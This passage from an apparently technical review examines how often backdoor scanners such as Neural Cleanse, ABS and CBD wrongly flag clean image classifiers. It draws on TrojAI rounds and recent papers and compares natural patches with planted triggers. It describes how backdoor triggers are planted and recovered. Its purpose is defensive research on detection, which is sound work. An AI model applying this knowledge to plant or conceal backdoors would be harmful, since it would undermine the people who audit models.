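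It probably wasn't flagged. The neighbouring table is for Caltech101, a collection of pictures of everyday objects. If this table is too, Neural Cleanse flagged no harmless class in any of the five models. It also found only one of the four planted targets, even though their masks were 2 to 17 times smaller than the clean model's. Large differences among the other classes could explain this, since they widen the estimated spread and lower the highest index any class can reach.

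The false positives appear in the results for the other datasets. Across all 50 models, Neural Cleanse flagged 140 of 2,180 harmless classes and only 4 of the 40 true targets. Subtracting the counts for the backdoored models leaves 19 flagged classes in the ten clean ones. Its scores separated clean from backdoored models no better than chance, partly because several of these attacks slightly change the whole image, so the size of the smallest patch may have little to do with what the attacker planted.

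## How often do scanners flag clean models?

The false positive rate depends heavily on the scanner and its settings. On one collection of 552 clean models, one scanner flagged 218 when it searched for triggers of one size and more than 400 when it searched for another. The best entries in the TrojAI competition had far fewer errors in common. In tests published since 2025, rates range from 0% to 100%.

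### The TrojAI image rounds

For each TrojAI round, the organisers trained a new set of models. They published some of these, labelled as clean or backdoored, so that teams could tune their detectors, and kept the rest on a government server for testing. Rounds 1 to 4 and Round 11 covered image classification. Each image was an invented traffic sign pasted onto a real street scene. About half the models had a backdoor, triggered by either a coloured polygon or an Instagram-style filter that changes the image's colours.

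Reese and colleagues explain in the final report that many of these triggers worked on only one victim class. During training, the organisers also put the polygon on signs of other classes and kept the correct labels, so that the model wouldn't learn that the polygon always meant the target class.

The published part of Round 2 had 552 clean and 552 backdoored models, with 22 architectures and 5 to 25 classes per model. Liu and colleagues report that up to 40% of the clean models had natural backdoors that were hard to distinguish from injected ones, and that most teams did poorly as a result.

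### What a larger size limit costs

Users of ABS, the scanner that mistook a traffic-sign symbol for a trigger, must set a maximum trigger size. The planted polygons in Round 2 covered between 85 and 3,200 pixels, so a low limit risks missing the large ones. But with a higher limit, more clean models have a natural trigger that fits, because a larger patch can hold more of what distinguishes one class from another. When Liu and colleagues raised the limit from 400 to 3,200 pixels, the number of clean models that ABS flagged rose to more than 400 of the 552.

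For their main experiments they chose limits between these extremes:

| Round | Size limit for patches | Polygon backdoors found | Clean models flagged, patch search | Clean models flagged, filter search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 900 pixels | 254 of 276 | 218 of 552 (39%) | 293 of 552 (53%) |
| 3 | 1,600 pixels | 235 of 252 | 208 of 504 (41%) | 334 of 504 (66%) |
| 4 | 1,200 pixels | 137 of 143 | 355 of 504 (70%) | 376 of 504 (75%) |

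The "up to 40%" figure probably comes from the 218 models in the first row. If so, it measures how often ABS raised an alarm, and nobody confirmed by other means that each of those models had a natural backdoor.

In Round 2, ABS missed only 22 polygon backdoors with a 900-pixel limit, even though some polygons were more than three times that size. Raising the limit to 3,200 pixels could have caught at most those 22, but would have flagged more than 180 additional clean models.

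These rates are high partly because Liu and colleagues wanted ABS to miss few backdoors, as they were testing EX-RAY, a filter that removes false positives afterwards. In Round 4, the organisers also supplied only 2 to 5 clean pictures, down from 10 to 20 in earlier rounds. A pattern that causes misclassification on so few pictures may fail on others, so many of the Round 4 alarms may not be natural backdoors.

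Developers of scanners often accept false positives to catch more backdoors. According to *Isolate Trigger* (2025), most methods tend towards overly aggressive detection because missing a backdoored class is far less tolerable than flagging a clean one. Whether that is sensible depends on how common backdoors are. By the Round 2 figures for polygons, a third of the models had a polygon backdoor, and 46% of the models that ABS flagged were clean. If only one model in a hundred had a polygon backdoor and the error rates stayed the same, about 98% of the flagged models would be clean.

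### Clean models that several teams misjudged

Reese and colleagues looked for clean models that many detectors got wrong. They took each team's best submission for a round and counted a clean model as misjudged if the detector gave it a probability above 50% of having a backdoor. If at least half the teams misjudged a model, they called it a "natural vulnerability candidate". These are their counts for the image classification rounds, all on test models:

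| Round | Clean test models | Misjudged by at least half the teams | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (June 2020) | 50 | 7 | 14% |
| 2 (August 2020) | 72 | 2 | 3% |
| 3 (December 2020) | 144 | 11 | 8% |
| 4 (February 2021) | 144 | 6 | 4% |
| 11 (September 2022) | 108 | 1 | 1% |

The total is 27 of 518, or about 5%. The final report gives a range of 4% to 14% for most rounds, but this range also covers other tasks. In Rounds 5 to 9, which used language models, the total was 89 of 1,080, or about 8%.

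For Round 2, the final report's 3% is far below the 40% from Liu and colleagues, mainly because the two figures cover different detectors. The 40% is for one scanner with no filter for natural triggers. The final report includes a team's best submission only if its average cross-entropy was 0.65 or lower. Cross-entropy penalises confident wrong answers, and a detector that gives every model a 50% probability of having a backdoor scores 0.69. On the Round 2 test models, ABS alone scored 0.685, so it would not have qualified. With EX-RAY added, it scored 0.324, the best result on the leaderboard when Liu and colleagues wrote. The 3% therefore measures the false positives that remained after teams had worked on removing them, so natural triggers could still have been common in Round 2.

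The two figures also come from different models. Liu and colleagues used the published training collection, while the final report used the hidden test collection. This difference probably doesn't explain the lower count, because Reese and colleagues found that detectors often overfit to the published models, which should make them do worse on the hidden ones.

A team can have a high false-positive rate even when the count of shared errors is low. If five teams each flagged a different fifth of the clean models, every team would have a rate of 20%, but no model would count as a candidate. The count also depends on how many teams qualified, since with only two, one team's mistake would be enough to make a model a candidate.

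A candidate does not necessarily have a natural trigger, because some teams' detectors examined the weights instead of searching for a trigger. Reese and colleagues also say that the false positives teams had to filter out were often ordinary misclassifications by an inaccurate model. They later searched for patches on Round 11 models and concluded that natural vulnerabilities did not appear to distort the programme's scores.

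### Do the misjudged models have anything in common?

For each round with enough candidates, Reese and colleagues used a permutation test to check whether the misjudged clean models were unusual in settings such as the number of classes, architecture or training method. The test compares the candidates with randomly chosen groups of the same size.

Take one numerical setting. For any group of models $A$, let $F_A(v)$ be the share of the group in which the setting is at most $v$. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between two groups is the largest gap between their curves:

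$$D(A,B)=\max_v\,|F_A(v)-F_B(v)|$$

The test draws 10,000 random groups $R_1,\dots,R_M$ and averages the distance from the candidate group $C$ to all of them:

$$\bar D(C)=\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M}D(C,R_j)$$

It then computes the same average for every random group, measured against the other random groups. If the candidates' average is larger than that of 95% of the random groups, the setting counts as significant. For a setting without a numerical order, such as the architecture, the test replaces $D$ with the largest difference in the share of any one category.

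In Round 4, one setting, epsilon, passed this mark. Adversarial training teaches a model to resist pictures deliberately altered to fool it by training it on such pictures, and epsilon limits how large the alterations may be. The six candidates had a larger epsilon on average than the other clean models, and most often the largest value available. But many models with a large epsilon were not candidates.

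This is weak evidence, because it comes from six models and each setting was tested separately. If twenty unrelated settings had no effect, there would still be a 64% chance that at least one passed the 95% mark. Two other findings support a real effect. Epsilon also stood out in Round 5, where the models classified text, and Reese and colleagues describe stronger adversarial training as a general tendency among candidates, though not in every round.

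### Adversarial training was supposed to help

According to Liu and colleagues, IARPA introduced adversarial training in Round 3, after most teams had struggled with Round 2, to move the classes further apart and suppress natural triggers. In one chapter of the final report, Reese and colleagues say that the organisers made models robust so that planted triggers would differ more clearly from adversarial examples, but in another they say that adversarial training was meant to help the models' training converge.

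There is some evidence that adversarial training reduced false positives. For patches of the same size, ABS flagged a smaller share of clean models in Round 3 than in Round 2, which Liu and colleagues attribute to adversarial training. But the share flagged by its filter search rose from 53% to 66%, possibly because resistance to small pixel changes gives little protection against a change of colour across the whole picture. The two rounds contained different models, so neither change isolates the effect of adversarial training.

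In Round 4, the models that teams misjudged had stronger adversarial training. This result doesn't contradict the other finding, although it seems to, because the two compare different things. Adversarial training could remove many natural triggers overall and still leave the most strongly trained models behaving in ways that confuse detectors.

The Round 4 correlation also does not show that adversarial training causes false positives. It could be due to chance or to how the models were selected. The organisers released only models that met an accuracy requirement, and strong adversarial training can make accurate classification harder. The models that met the requirement despite strong adversarial training may therefore differ from the rest in other ways. Even if adversarial training did cause the false positives, the reason might be how the detectors were tuned rather than natural triggers.

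Other analyses in the final report don't settle the question. An analysis of backdoored models in Round 4 suggested a link between adversarial training and the best detector's score. The effect was small, and models with the middle level of training iterations seemed easiest to detect, so more training did not simply make detection harder. In Round 10, where the models located objects in pictures, detectors showed no sensitivity to epsilon. Testing for a cause would require training otherwise identical clean models with and without adversarial training and running the same scanners on both.

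### False positives in recent benchmarks

Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025), in *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, measured false positives outside TrojAI. They trained ten clean models on each of three picture collections and ran each scanner five times per model with different random starts. The table gives the share of these 50 runs that ended in a false alarm:

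| Scanner | CIFAR-10, 10 classes | German road signs, 43 classes | TinyImageNet subset, 40 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 28% | 38% | 90% |
| PT-RED | 38% | 58% | 0% |
| UNICORN | 48% | 54% | not tested |
| MMBD | 14% | 24% | 22% |
| MMBD-CSO | 4% | 14% | 12% |

PT-RED, developed by Xiang and colleagues, searches for faint changes. In 2019 they reported no false positives on 25 clean CIFAR-10 models. UNICORN also tries to learn how the attacker applies the trigger. MMBD uses no clean pictures and looks for an input that makes one class win by an unusually large margin. MMBD-CSO is Yang and colleagues' own new method, and they reported its low false-positive rates themselves. They also tested BTI-DBF, which flagged every clean model in its published form, so they added a threshold and tried two values. Even with the value meant to minimise false positives, BTI-DBF raised false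 alarms in 60% of runs on CIFAR-10 and in all runs on road signs, compared with 18% on TinyImageNet.

On the TinyImageNet models, Neural Cleanse raised an alarm in 90% of runs and PT-RED in none. The false-positive rate therefore depends on the scanner as well as the models.

The number of classes only partly explains Neural Cleanse's false alarms. If trigger sizes were independent and normally distributed, the false positive rate would be 21% for 10 classes, 60% for 40 and 63% for 43. The observed rate on CIFAR-10, which has 10 classes, is fairly close to this prediction at 28%. But the rate is 38% for the road-sign models, which have 43 classes, and 90% for the TinyImageNet models, which have 40. Most of that difference must come from something about the pictures, the architectures or the search.

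The random start also affects the result. A rate of 28% means 14 alarms in 50 runs, with five runs per model. Since 14 isn't a multiple of five, Neural Cleanse must have flagged at least one clean CIFAR-10 model on some runs but not others. Because each collection had only ten models, these percentages are less precise than percentages from 50 independent tests would be.

Yang and colleagues attribute false alarms to classes with unusually strong or distinctive features, which can produce extreme scores even in a clean model. Liu and colleagues attribute them to classes that are too similar, such as the two blue octagons. Both explanations can hold. Similar classes give label-specific triggers, while a class with one very distinctive feature may be easy to reach from every other class, which gives a universal trigger. Distinctive features explain at most part of the problem, however. When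 Yang and colleagues modified Neural Cleanse to avoid a class's own features, its false-alarm rate fell to 26% on road signs and 72% on TinyImageNet, but it rose slightly on CIFAR-10, to 30%.

Two newer detectors also flag some clean models. In *CLIP-Inspector*, Jindal and colleagues report that their scanner wrongly flagged one of ten clean models. That model classified pictures from FGVC, a collection of aircraft types that often differ only in small details. This fits the explanation based on similar classes, though one model is weak evidence. The detector in *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) looks for the target class without relying on trigger inversion. It trains a small add-on to push the model towards each class, and checks whether the model adapts to one class unusually easily. It wrongly flagged 12 of 48 clean image models (25%).

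## Are natural triggers as strong as planted ones?

In TrojAI models, natural triggers were clearly weaker than planted triggers of the same size and placement. In public CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers, Tao and colleagues found natural patches with attack success rates (ASRs) of around 90%. These results conflict less than they appear to, because the searches allowed different patches and the models were trained differently.

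*Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) claimed that a planted trigger usually has a much higher ASR than a universal patch computed for a finished model, especially if the attacker wants a particular target class. The best test of this claim is Reese and colleagues' experiment on the models from Round 11, the last TrojAI round on image classification.

### Patches that an attacker might have planted

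NIST, the US standards institute that hosted the tests, describes Round 11 in *image-classification-sep2022*, which lists 216 test models, half of them backdoored. Each model was a ResNet-50, a MobileNetV2 or a vision transformer, and some had up to about 130 classes of invented traffic signs. A backdoored model had one, two or four polygon or filter triggers.

Reese and colleagues wanted to know whether clean models respond to patches that behave like the planted polygons. They left out filters because teams usually detected those by other means and used trigger inversion mainly for polygons. They also ruled out most of the patches a computer could produce, because software can put a patch anywhere in a picture, but a real sticker has to lie on a surface in the scene, and it is hard to estimate automatically how plausible each placement is. The polygons were a convenient standard for comparison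 because the organisers had used them as triggers and the teams had tuned their detectors to them.

A fair comparison also requires processing natural patches the same way as planted ones. To make a poisoned training picture, the organisers pasted a sign onto a street scene, added the trigger, and then applied effects such as rain and fog. Searching for a patch requires calculating how changing each of its pixels would change the model's output. The original program doesn't allow this, because it places triggers by trial and error and some of its weather effects are not differentiable. Reese and colleagues worked around both obstacles and obtained pictures essentially identical to those used in training.

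They optimised each patch to make the model consistently misclassify pictures of a randomly chosen victim class. For each of the 216 models, they tried six kinds of patch and ran five searches per kind from different random starts, for a total of 6,480 searches.

| Patch | Size | ASR of the optimised patches |
|---|---|---|
| Corner, large | 48 by 48 pixels, 3.5% of the picture | consistently high |
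| Corner, medium | 32 by 32 pixels, 1.6% of the picture | slightly lower, with more spread between models |
| Corner, small | 16 by 16 pixels, 0.4% of the picture | median mostly below 20%, but high for some models |
| On the sign, large | 50–75% of the sign | similar to large corner patches, with more spread |
| On the sign, medium | 35–50% of the sign | lower, with more spread |
| On the sign, small | 5–15% of the sign | higher on average than for small corner patches |

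The last row matters most because its patches match the planted polygons. The large corner patches are less alarming than their ASRs suggest because, as Reese and colleagues explain, such a patch in effect becomes the main sign in the picture. The models trained on pictures with signs in random places, so a model that responds to something sign-like in the corner is doing roughly what it was trained to do.

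For all six kinds, the ASRs were distributed similarly in clean and backdoored models, and averaged slightly lower in the backdoored ones. The exception was a group of very effective small and medium patches on the sign, which appeared only in backdoored models.

### When the search finds the attacker's trigger

To explain this group, Reese and colleagues looked at small on-sign patches with an ASR above 80% in backdoored models. When the victim class had a planted trigger, 73% of the patches caused the same misclassification as that trigger. Most of these patches also looked like the original polygon. One patch reproduced the effect of a planted colour filter.

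When the victim class had no planted trigger, 18% of the patches still led to the target class of some trigger in the model. This is probably more than coincidence, because in a model with 60 classes and two planted targets, a random wrong class would be one of those targets about 3% of the time. The planted behaviour may have spread to some classes without a planted trigger, even though the organisers had trained the models to ignore triggers on those classes.

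Neither percentage comes with a sample size. In a model with dozens of classes, a randomly chosen victim class rarely has a planted trigger, so the 73% may be based on only a few dozen patches.

Reese and colleagues then removed every patch that shared a victim or target class with a planted trigger. The remaining patches had similar ASRs in clean and backdoored models. The researchers conclude that no small on-sign patch exceeded 80%, while planted triggers worked almost 100% of the time. As written, their sentence applies the 80% limit to patches that did share a class with a planted trigger, but a "not" seems to be missing, since those patches include the recovered triggers.

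Even with that correction, the 80% ceiling is hard to reconcile with the 18%. If the 18% is a share of only the patches above 80%, the other 82% of those patches shared neither a victim nor a target class with a planted trigger, so they would contradict the ceiling. Perhaps the percentages include weaker patches, or the ceiling applies to the median of the five searches. The exact ceiling is therefore doubtful, but it is clearer that very effective small patches appeared only in backdoored models.

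### Black, noisy and foreign patches

A patch hides part of the sign, which alone might change the label. To test this, Reese and colleagues replaced the optimised patches with black patches, random noise, and signs the model had never learned to classify.

Black and noisy patches in the corner had no effect at any size, presumably because the models treated them as background. Foreign signs there worked on some models, but far less well than optimised patches. All three did better when placed on the sign itself, where black patches were the most effective of the three. At the smallest size, noisy patches and foreign signs almost always had an ASR below 10%, while a few black patches had a higher one. Hiding part of the sign therefore explains some of the misclassifications, but the optimised patches always did best.

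A sign from one of the model's own classes would have been a useful fourth replacement. If such a sign in the corner worked as well as an optimised patch of the same size, the model would just be labelling one of two valid signs in the image. The foreign signs can't be used to test this because the model has no correct label for them.

### Why public classifiers gave higher rates

Universal patches on the 20 public CIFAR-10 models averaged an ASR of 88.31%, and the small patch on the ImageNet VGG16 reached 93.82%. The natural triggers in Round 11 were weaker, which several differences between the experiments could explain.

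Size probably accounts for much of the gap. Tao and colleagues accepted patches covering up to 6% of the picture. That is more than even the large corner patch in Round 11 covered, and that patch also worked on nearly all models. The VGG16 patch, at 0.9%, lies between the small corner patch, which usually failed, and the medium one, which usually worked. Corner patches in Round 11 were therefore not obviously weaker than patches of comparable size in public models. The small on-sign patches are harder to compare because Reese and colleagues give their size only as a share of the sign. On a sign that filled a fifth of the picture, they would cover 1% to 3% of the picture.

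Placement matters too, though the available measurements suggest a smaller effect. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* (2025), using image segmentation to help place each patch raised the success rate by an average of 8 percentage points over random placement and 13 over a few fixed positions. Tao and colleagues searched for the position as well as the pattern, whereas the Round 11 patches had to go in the top right corner or on the sign.

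The choice of target class can make a much larger difference. Lennon, Drenkow and Burlina (2021), in *Patch Attack Invariance*, optimised patches for 15 ImageNet target classes on a ResNet-50. They had picked five easy, five middling and five hard targets based on earlier trials. When they optimised the patches for every in-plane rotation and tested them at every angle, the average success rates were 81% for the easy targets, 49% for the middling ones and 2% for the hard ones.

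Tao and colleagues reported only the best of five or six random targets per model. If a third of all classes were easy targets, five random draws would include at least one 87% of the time, so the average could be high even if most classes were harder to reach. But the Round 11 search had an advantage too, because it needed a patch for only one victim class. Reese and colleagues also describe no fixed target, so the search could apparently use whichever wrong label was easiest to produce.

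Rain, fog and other changes to the picture put natural patches at a disadvantage. The model was trained on planted triggers under the same weather effects, but a natural patch has to work under all of them without that training. In the rotation experiment by Lennon and colleagues, patches optimised only for the upright position worked almost every time on easy and middling targets when upright, but failed as soon as they were turned. Patches for middling targets that were optimised for all angles succeeded between 40% and 80% of the time at every angle. Having to work in all weather probably lowers a patch's success rate in the same way, though nobody has repeated the Round 11 searches without weather effects.

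### Could adversarial training have weakened the patches?

Round 11 models had adversarial training of varying strength, which could be the cause. However, this training teaches a model to resist slight changes across the whole image, while a patch completely replaces a few pixels.

Tao and colleagues also searched for patches on five adversarially trained ImageNet models. On those with weaker training, patches within the size limit still had attack success rates above 70%. The model with the strongest training required a patch well over the limit, but it classified only 56.13% of ordinary pictures correctly, compared with 75.80% for a normal model. TrojAI's accuracy requirement may have ruled out training that strong, although classifying its invented traffic signs is easier than classifying ImageNet pictures.

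Metzen, Finnie and Hutmacher (2021), in *Meta Adversarial Training against Universal Patches*, measured how well different kinds of training protect a classifier for Tiny ImageNet, which contains 64-by-64-pixel pictures, against patches covering about 14% of the picture. The strongest patch cut the accuracy of a normally trained model to 2% and that of an adversarially trained one to 6%. Metzen and colleagues then trained a model on correctly labeled pictures with patches, using 1,000 patches that were each aimed at a particular class and continually adapted as the model changed. This model's accuracy under the strongest patch was 53%. Its accuracy on ordinary pictures was 59%, slightly higher than with normal training.

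Round 11 included a simpler form of such training. According to NIST, the organisers added far more harmless triggers to the training images than before, including the images for clean models, without changing the labels. Clean models may therefore have learned to ignore patches on signs, which would help explain why small natural patches were weak. But these triggers were polygons that were not adapted to the model. When Metzen and colleagues tested an older training method that adapts only a single patch, accuracy under the strongest attack was 9%.

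The same older method shows how a weak search can make a model look safe. Accuracy with this method was 41% against patches from searches that started with random pixels, but 9% when the searches started with a piece of a real picture. The starting point made almost no difference for the normally and adversarially trained models. If the Round 11 models had learned to resist patches, searches from random starts may have missed some of their strongest natural triggers. Those searches did find planted triggers, but planted triggers may be easier to find.

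Size and the harmless polygons seem to be better explanations than ordinary adversarial training. Reese and colleagues don't break down the patches' ASRs by strength of adversarial training, though doing so would directly test its effect using the existing models.

### Planted triggers are not always reliable

The TrojAI triggers worked almost every time because the organisers built them to. Other planted triggers are weaker. Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020), in *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken*, planted a 30-by-30-pixel trigger in small ImageNet classifiers by three methods. The trigger's ASR was 90% to 94% in models with two classes, but only 59% to 75% in models with five. Many natural patches in public classifiers have a higher ASR than that, so planted triggers are not always stronger.

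A backdoored model can also be more vulnerable to other triggers than to the planted one. Sun and colleagues made each classifier more robust by adding noise to its inputs and then removing the noise with a second network. They then computed strongly altered images that fooled the more robust version, and a person picked out suspicious patches of colour or cropped regions to use as new triggers. The best of these beat the original trigger in all six comparisons. In one five-class model, the ASR rose from 72.6% to 89.2%.

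In a user study, people unfamiliar with backdoors applied the method to models from TrojAI's Round 0, a trial round. Their patches had an average ASR of 97% on backdoored models and 6% on clean ones, a much wider gap than in Round 11. But the participants chose suspicious regions by eye and did not optimise patches against the clean models, so the 6% is weak evidence of how strong the best natural trigger in those models would be.

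### Patch strength and false positives

Reese and colleagues hoped to learn whether clean models with strong natural patches are the ones that scanners wrongly flag. Round 11 was a poor choice for this because only one of its 108 clean models was misjudged by at least half the teams, and one model isn't enough to establish a correlation or rule one out.

A better test on the same models would compare each team's detector's backdoor probabilities with patch strength across all 108 clean models, but Reese and colleagues report no such comparison. Their results show that planted triggers in Round 11 were stronger than natural patches of the same form, but a scanner that allows larger patches or a lower ASR could still raise false alarms.

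## Can clean reference models give a better threshold?

Neural Cleanse compares the classes of a single model, so its cut-off depends on an assumption about how much trigger sizes vary in clean models. Users who have other models known to be clean can measure this variation instead. They run the scanner on each of these reference models and record the most suspicious score of any class, such as the smallest trigger or the highest anomaly index. They then flag a new model only if its most suspicious score is more extreme than nearly all of the recorded scores. If the reference models resemble the new one, this sets the false-positive rate, but such models are hard to get.

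### Ranking a new model among clean ones

Recording one score per model accounts for the number of classes, because a ten-class reference model has the same ten chances of producing an extreme score as a new ten-class model. The user can therefore find the right cut-off by counting reference scores, without a formula or any assumption about how trigger sizes are distributed. The method even works for two-class models, where the anomaly index is always 0.67, because the user can compare trigger sizes between models.

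The conformal p-value turns the count into a probability. If $s$ is the new model's score and $s_1,\dots,s_n$ are the scores of $n$ reference models, with higher scores more suspicious, then

$$p=\frac{1+\#\{i:\ s_i\ge s\}}{n+1}$$

If the new model is clean and comparable to the reference models, its score is equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ places in the ranking. The chance of a p-value of 5% or less is therefore at most 5%, whatever the distribution of the scores. For the clean ten-class model whose highest index was 2.25, about 12 of 99 reference models would score at least as high if trigger sizes were independent and normally distributed. That gives a p-value of 13%, so the model would pass.

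With $n$ reference models, the p-value can never be lower than $1/(n+1)$. That is 4.8% with 20 models, and reaching 1% takes 99. *IDEA* (2026), which looks for backdoors in AI agents that operate apps, uses an equivalent rule. It sets the threshold at the $\lceil(n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$-th lowest reference score, where $\alpha$ is the false-positive rate the user will accept. If there aren't that many scores, the threshold is infinite. With 15 reference models and $\alpha = 5\%$, for example, the detector would never raise an alarm.

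These rates are averages over all the reference sets a user might have drawn, but a user has only one set, and the rate for that set may be worse than the average. The table assumes that the user flags a model only if it scores higher than every reference model.

| Clean reference models | Lowest possible p-value, and average false-positive rate | Rate that one reference set in twenty exceeds |
|---|---|---|
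| 4 | 20% | 53% |
| 14 | 6.7% | 19% |
| 20 | 4.8% | 14% |
| 99 | 1% | 3% |

The first row describes a real case. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) chose a threshold that flagged none of four clean adapters (small add-ons for a language model). The paper warns that this threshold reflects only those four, not clean adapters in general.

Calibrating the threshold doesn't make a scanner better at separating clean from backdoored models. In TrojAI's second round, ABS flagged 39% of the clean models. A stricter threshold could reduce that to 5%, but ABS would then miss any planted trigger that looked no more suspicious than the natural ones in the 34% it no longer flagged.

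### When the reference models don't match

The p-value is valid only if the new model, supposing it is clean, is exchangeable with the reference models, meaning that their scores would be equally probable in any order. Models trained on the same images with the same settings but different random initializations meet this condition. A model with different training images, more classes, a different architecture or different augmentation (random crops and flips during training) may not meet it.

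Differences in adversarial training between the reference models and the model being tested can cause errors in both directions. The most strongly trained ImageNet model that Tao and colleagues tested needed a much larger patch than ordinary models do. If all the reference models were like that one, an ordinary clean model's trigger would look unusually small, and the user would flag the model. If the reference models were ordinary instead, a planted trigger in a strongly trained model might look normal.

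A threshold set from clean reference models can produce false positives when a new clean model differs in a single training setting. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a detector for language models that examines how fine-tuning changed the weights and sets its threshold at the highest score among held-out clean models. In a test on six clean models, it flagged two, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Their scores exceeded the threshold by only 5% and 6%. Rescaling the weight changes to a typical size removed both false positives, and the detector still caught every backdoored model in that run. However, this corrects only the mismatch that the researchers tested.

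### A detector with a bound on false positives

Xiang, Xiong and Li (2023), in *CBD*, built a "certified backdoor detector" on this kind of calibration. It doesn't search for triggers. It takes one picture from each of the model's $K$ classes, makes 1,024 copies of each with random noise, and records what share of the copies the model assigns to each class. The score is

$$s(w)=\max_j\ \frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_j(x_k\mid w,\sigma)$$

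Here $w$ is the model's weights, $x_k$ is the picture from class $k$, and $p_j(x_k\mid w,\sigma)$ is the share of its noisy copies that the model assigns to class $j$ when the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$. Xiang and colleagues call the score the local dominant probability. If the noise never changes a label, every class receives $1/K$ of the copies and the score is at its minimum. If copies of many different pictures end up in one class, the score approaches 1. They argue that a small planted trigger that still works under noise puts a region of the target class close to every picture, so random noise often moves pictures into that region.

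A clean model can also put most noisy pictures in one class, much as GoogLeNet had dominant labels under a universal perturbation. In one experiment, clean classifiers for the ten digits of house numbers had an average score of about 0.44, although the lowest possible score is 0.1. Xiang and colleagues also used strong noise, raising it until their reference models gave noisy copies the original class less than 10% of the time, which is no better than guessing among ten classes. A high score alone is therefore weak evidence of an attack and must be compared with the scores of clean models.

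The user trains these reference models, called shadow models, on a small set of clean images, using the same architecture as the suspect model. Xiang and colleagues trained 100 shadow models for each of three image datasets, using 5,000 reserved images per dataset. Training on so few images sometimes produces extreme scores, which raise the threshold, so the user may discard the $m$ highest reference scores.

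Xiang and colleagues prove that, over the random choice of shadow models, the false-positive rate is no larger, in distribution, than a $\mathrm{Beta}(m+l+1,\,N-m-l)$ variable, which has mean $(m+l+1)/(N+1)$. Here $N$ is the number of shadow models, $\alpha$ is the significance level, and $l=\lfloor\alpha(N-m+1)\rfloor$. Instead of exchangeability, the proof assumes a one-sided condition called stochastic dominance, which means that a shadow model is at least as likely to exceed any given score as a clean model under inspection. Shadow models may therefore be worse than the inspected ones, as long as this only makes their scores higher.

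The next table gives this average for 100 shadow models at the 5% level, along with the measured rates. The last column averages over three kinds of planted trigger and all three collections.

| Detector | Average rate the bound allows | Clean road-sign models flagged | Clean house-number models flagged | Clean CIFAR-10 models flagged | Backdoored models found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBD, no scores discarded | 5.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 77.2% |
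| CBD, top 10% discarded | 14.9% | 0% | 0% | 20% | 86.1% |
| CBD, top 20% discarded | 24.8% | 0% | 0% | 25% | 88.9% |
| Neural Cleanse | none | 20% | 40% | 20% | 67.8% |

Discarding the highest scores catches more backdoors but also produces more false positives. The user trained the discarded models on clean pictures, so their scores are real examples of how high a clean model can score. With 20% discarded, the nominal level is still 5%, but the bound allows an average false positive rate of nearly 25%, which matches the rate for the CIFAR-10 models.

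Even with nothing discarded, the average false positive rate allowed is slightly above 5%, because CBD's p-value omits the 1 usually added to the numerator. The p-value can therefore be zero, even with only ten shadow models. A clean model exchangeable with those ten has a 9% chance of scoring above all of them, and CBD would report that as significant at the 5% level. The bound accounts for this.

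The zeros in the table don't rule out a substantial false-positive rate. All the measured rates are multiples of 5%, which suggests 20 clean models per collection, and no alarms in 20 models is compatible with a true rate of up to 17%, the upper end of an exact 95% interval. *IDEA* reports such an interval with each measured rate. By the same calculation, the 12 alarms on 48 clean models in *LoRA as Oracle* are compatible with a true rate of 14% to 40%. In another experiment with 50 clean models per collection, Xiang and colleagues measured false-positive rates of 0% for road signs and house numbers, 6% for CIFAR-10 and 10% for TinyImageNet, at the settings that gave the strongest detection guarantees.

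The bound applies to clean models as a group. If one clean model has a strongly dominant class, CBD will probably flag it every time. The user also can't check the dominance condition without fully trained clean models. Xiang and colleagues had such models and found that the condition held on all four collections. They also tested the formula by calibrating on some of 300 road-sign shadow models and measuring the false-positive rate on the rest. The formula held, but the calibration and test models came from the same training procedure, so the test could not show what happens when the two differ.

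Ten shadow models reportedly detect backdoors about as well as 100, and the measured false-positive rates are the same when 20% of the scores are discarded. However, the risk of an unlucky reference set is much higher with ten models. One in twenty sets of ten could have a false-positive rate above 51%, compared with 32% for sets of 100.

"Certified" mainly refers to a second guarantee, that CBD will detect any planted trigger that is faint enough and robust enough to noise. This guarantee covers few visible patches. On CIFAR-10, with nothing discarded, CBD detected half the models with a 2-by-2-pixel patch and could guarantee detection for only 5% of them.

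### Learning from backdoored models as well

Some detectors also use backdoored reference models. In *Universal Litmus Patterns*, Kolouri, Saha and colleagues (2020) trained a detector on whole classifiers, each labelled as clean or backdoored. The detector feeds a few artificial pictures to a classifier and judges the classifier by its outputs. Training adjusts both the pictures and the rule for judging the outputs to separate the two groups as well as possible.

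For each of four image datasets, Kolouri and colleagues used about 2,000 networks, half of them backdoored. They drew 20 small triggers by hand, using ten for training and the other ten for testing. The area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a random backdoored model scores higher than a random clean one, was close to 1 on CIFAR-10 and handwritten digits, 0.96 on road signs and 0.94 on Tiny-ImageNet.

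The test triggers were new to the detector, but they were patches of the same size and style as the earlier ones and were planted in the same way. The clean test models also came from the same training procedure as the clean reference models. The high scores are therefore little evidence of how well the detector would work on models from other sources. They also don't give a false-positive rate, which depends on the threshold the user chooses.

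In principle, such a detector could learn not to flag clean models for natural triggers if enough of its clean training models have them. Training mostly on clean models without strong natural triggers would not teach it this.

MNTD (2021) also trains a classifier of classifiers. Mirzaei, Ansari and colleagues (2024), in *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples*, write that both methods do well on known attacks but fail on new ones. Xiang and colleagues showed at least that MNTD's results can vary widely. With its threshold set to flag 5% of clean models, MNTD found 75% to 100% of the backdoored CIFAR-10 models, depending on the trigger, but at most 20% of the backdoored road-sign models and 15% of the backdoored house-number models. Their tests don't establish why, because the images, architectures and triggers all differed.

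### Detectors on models from another round

The TrojAI final report includes a more direct test of detectors on unfamiliar models. Reese and colleagues ran the detectors submitted for each of Rounds 2, 3 and 4 on the models from the other two rounds. All three rounds used the same kinds of pictures and triggers, so the change was much smaller than switching to an arbitrary downloaded classifier.

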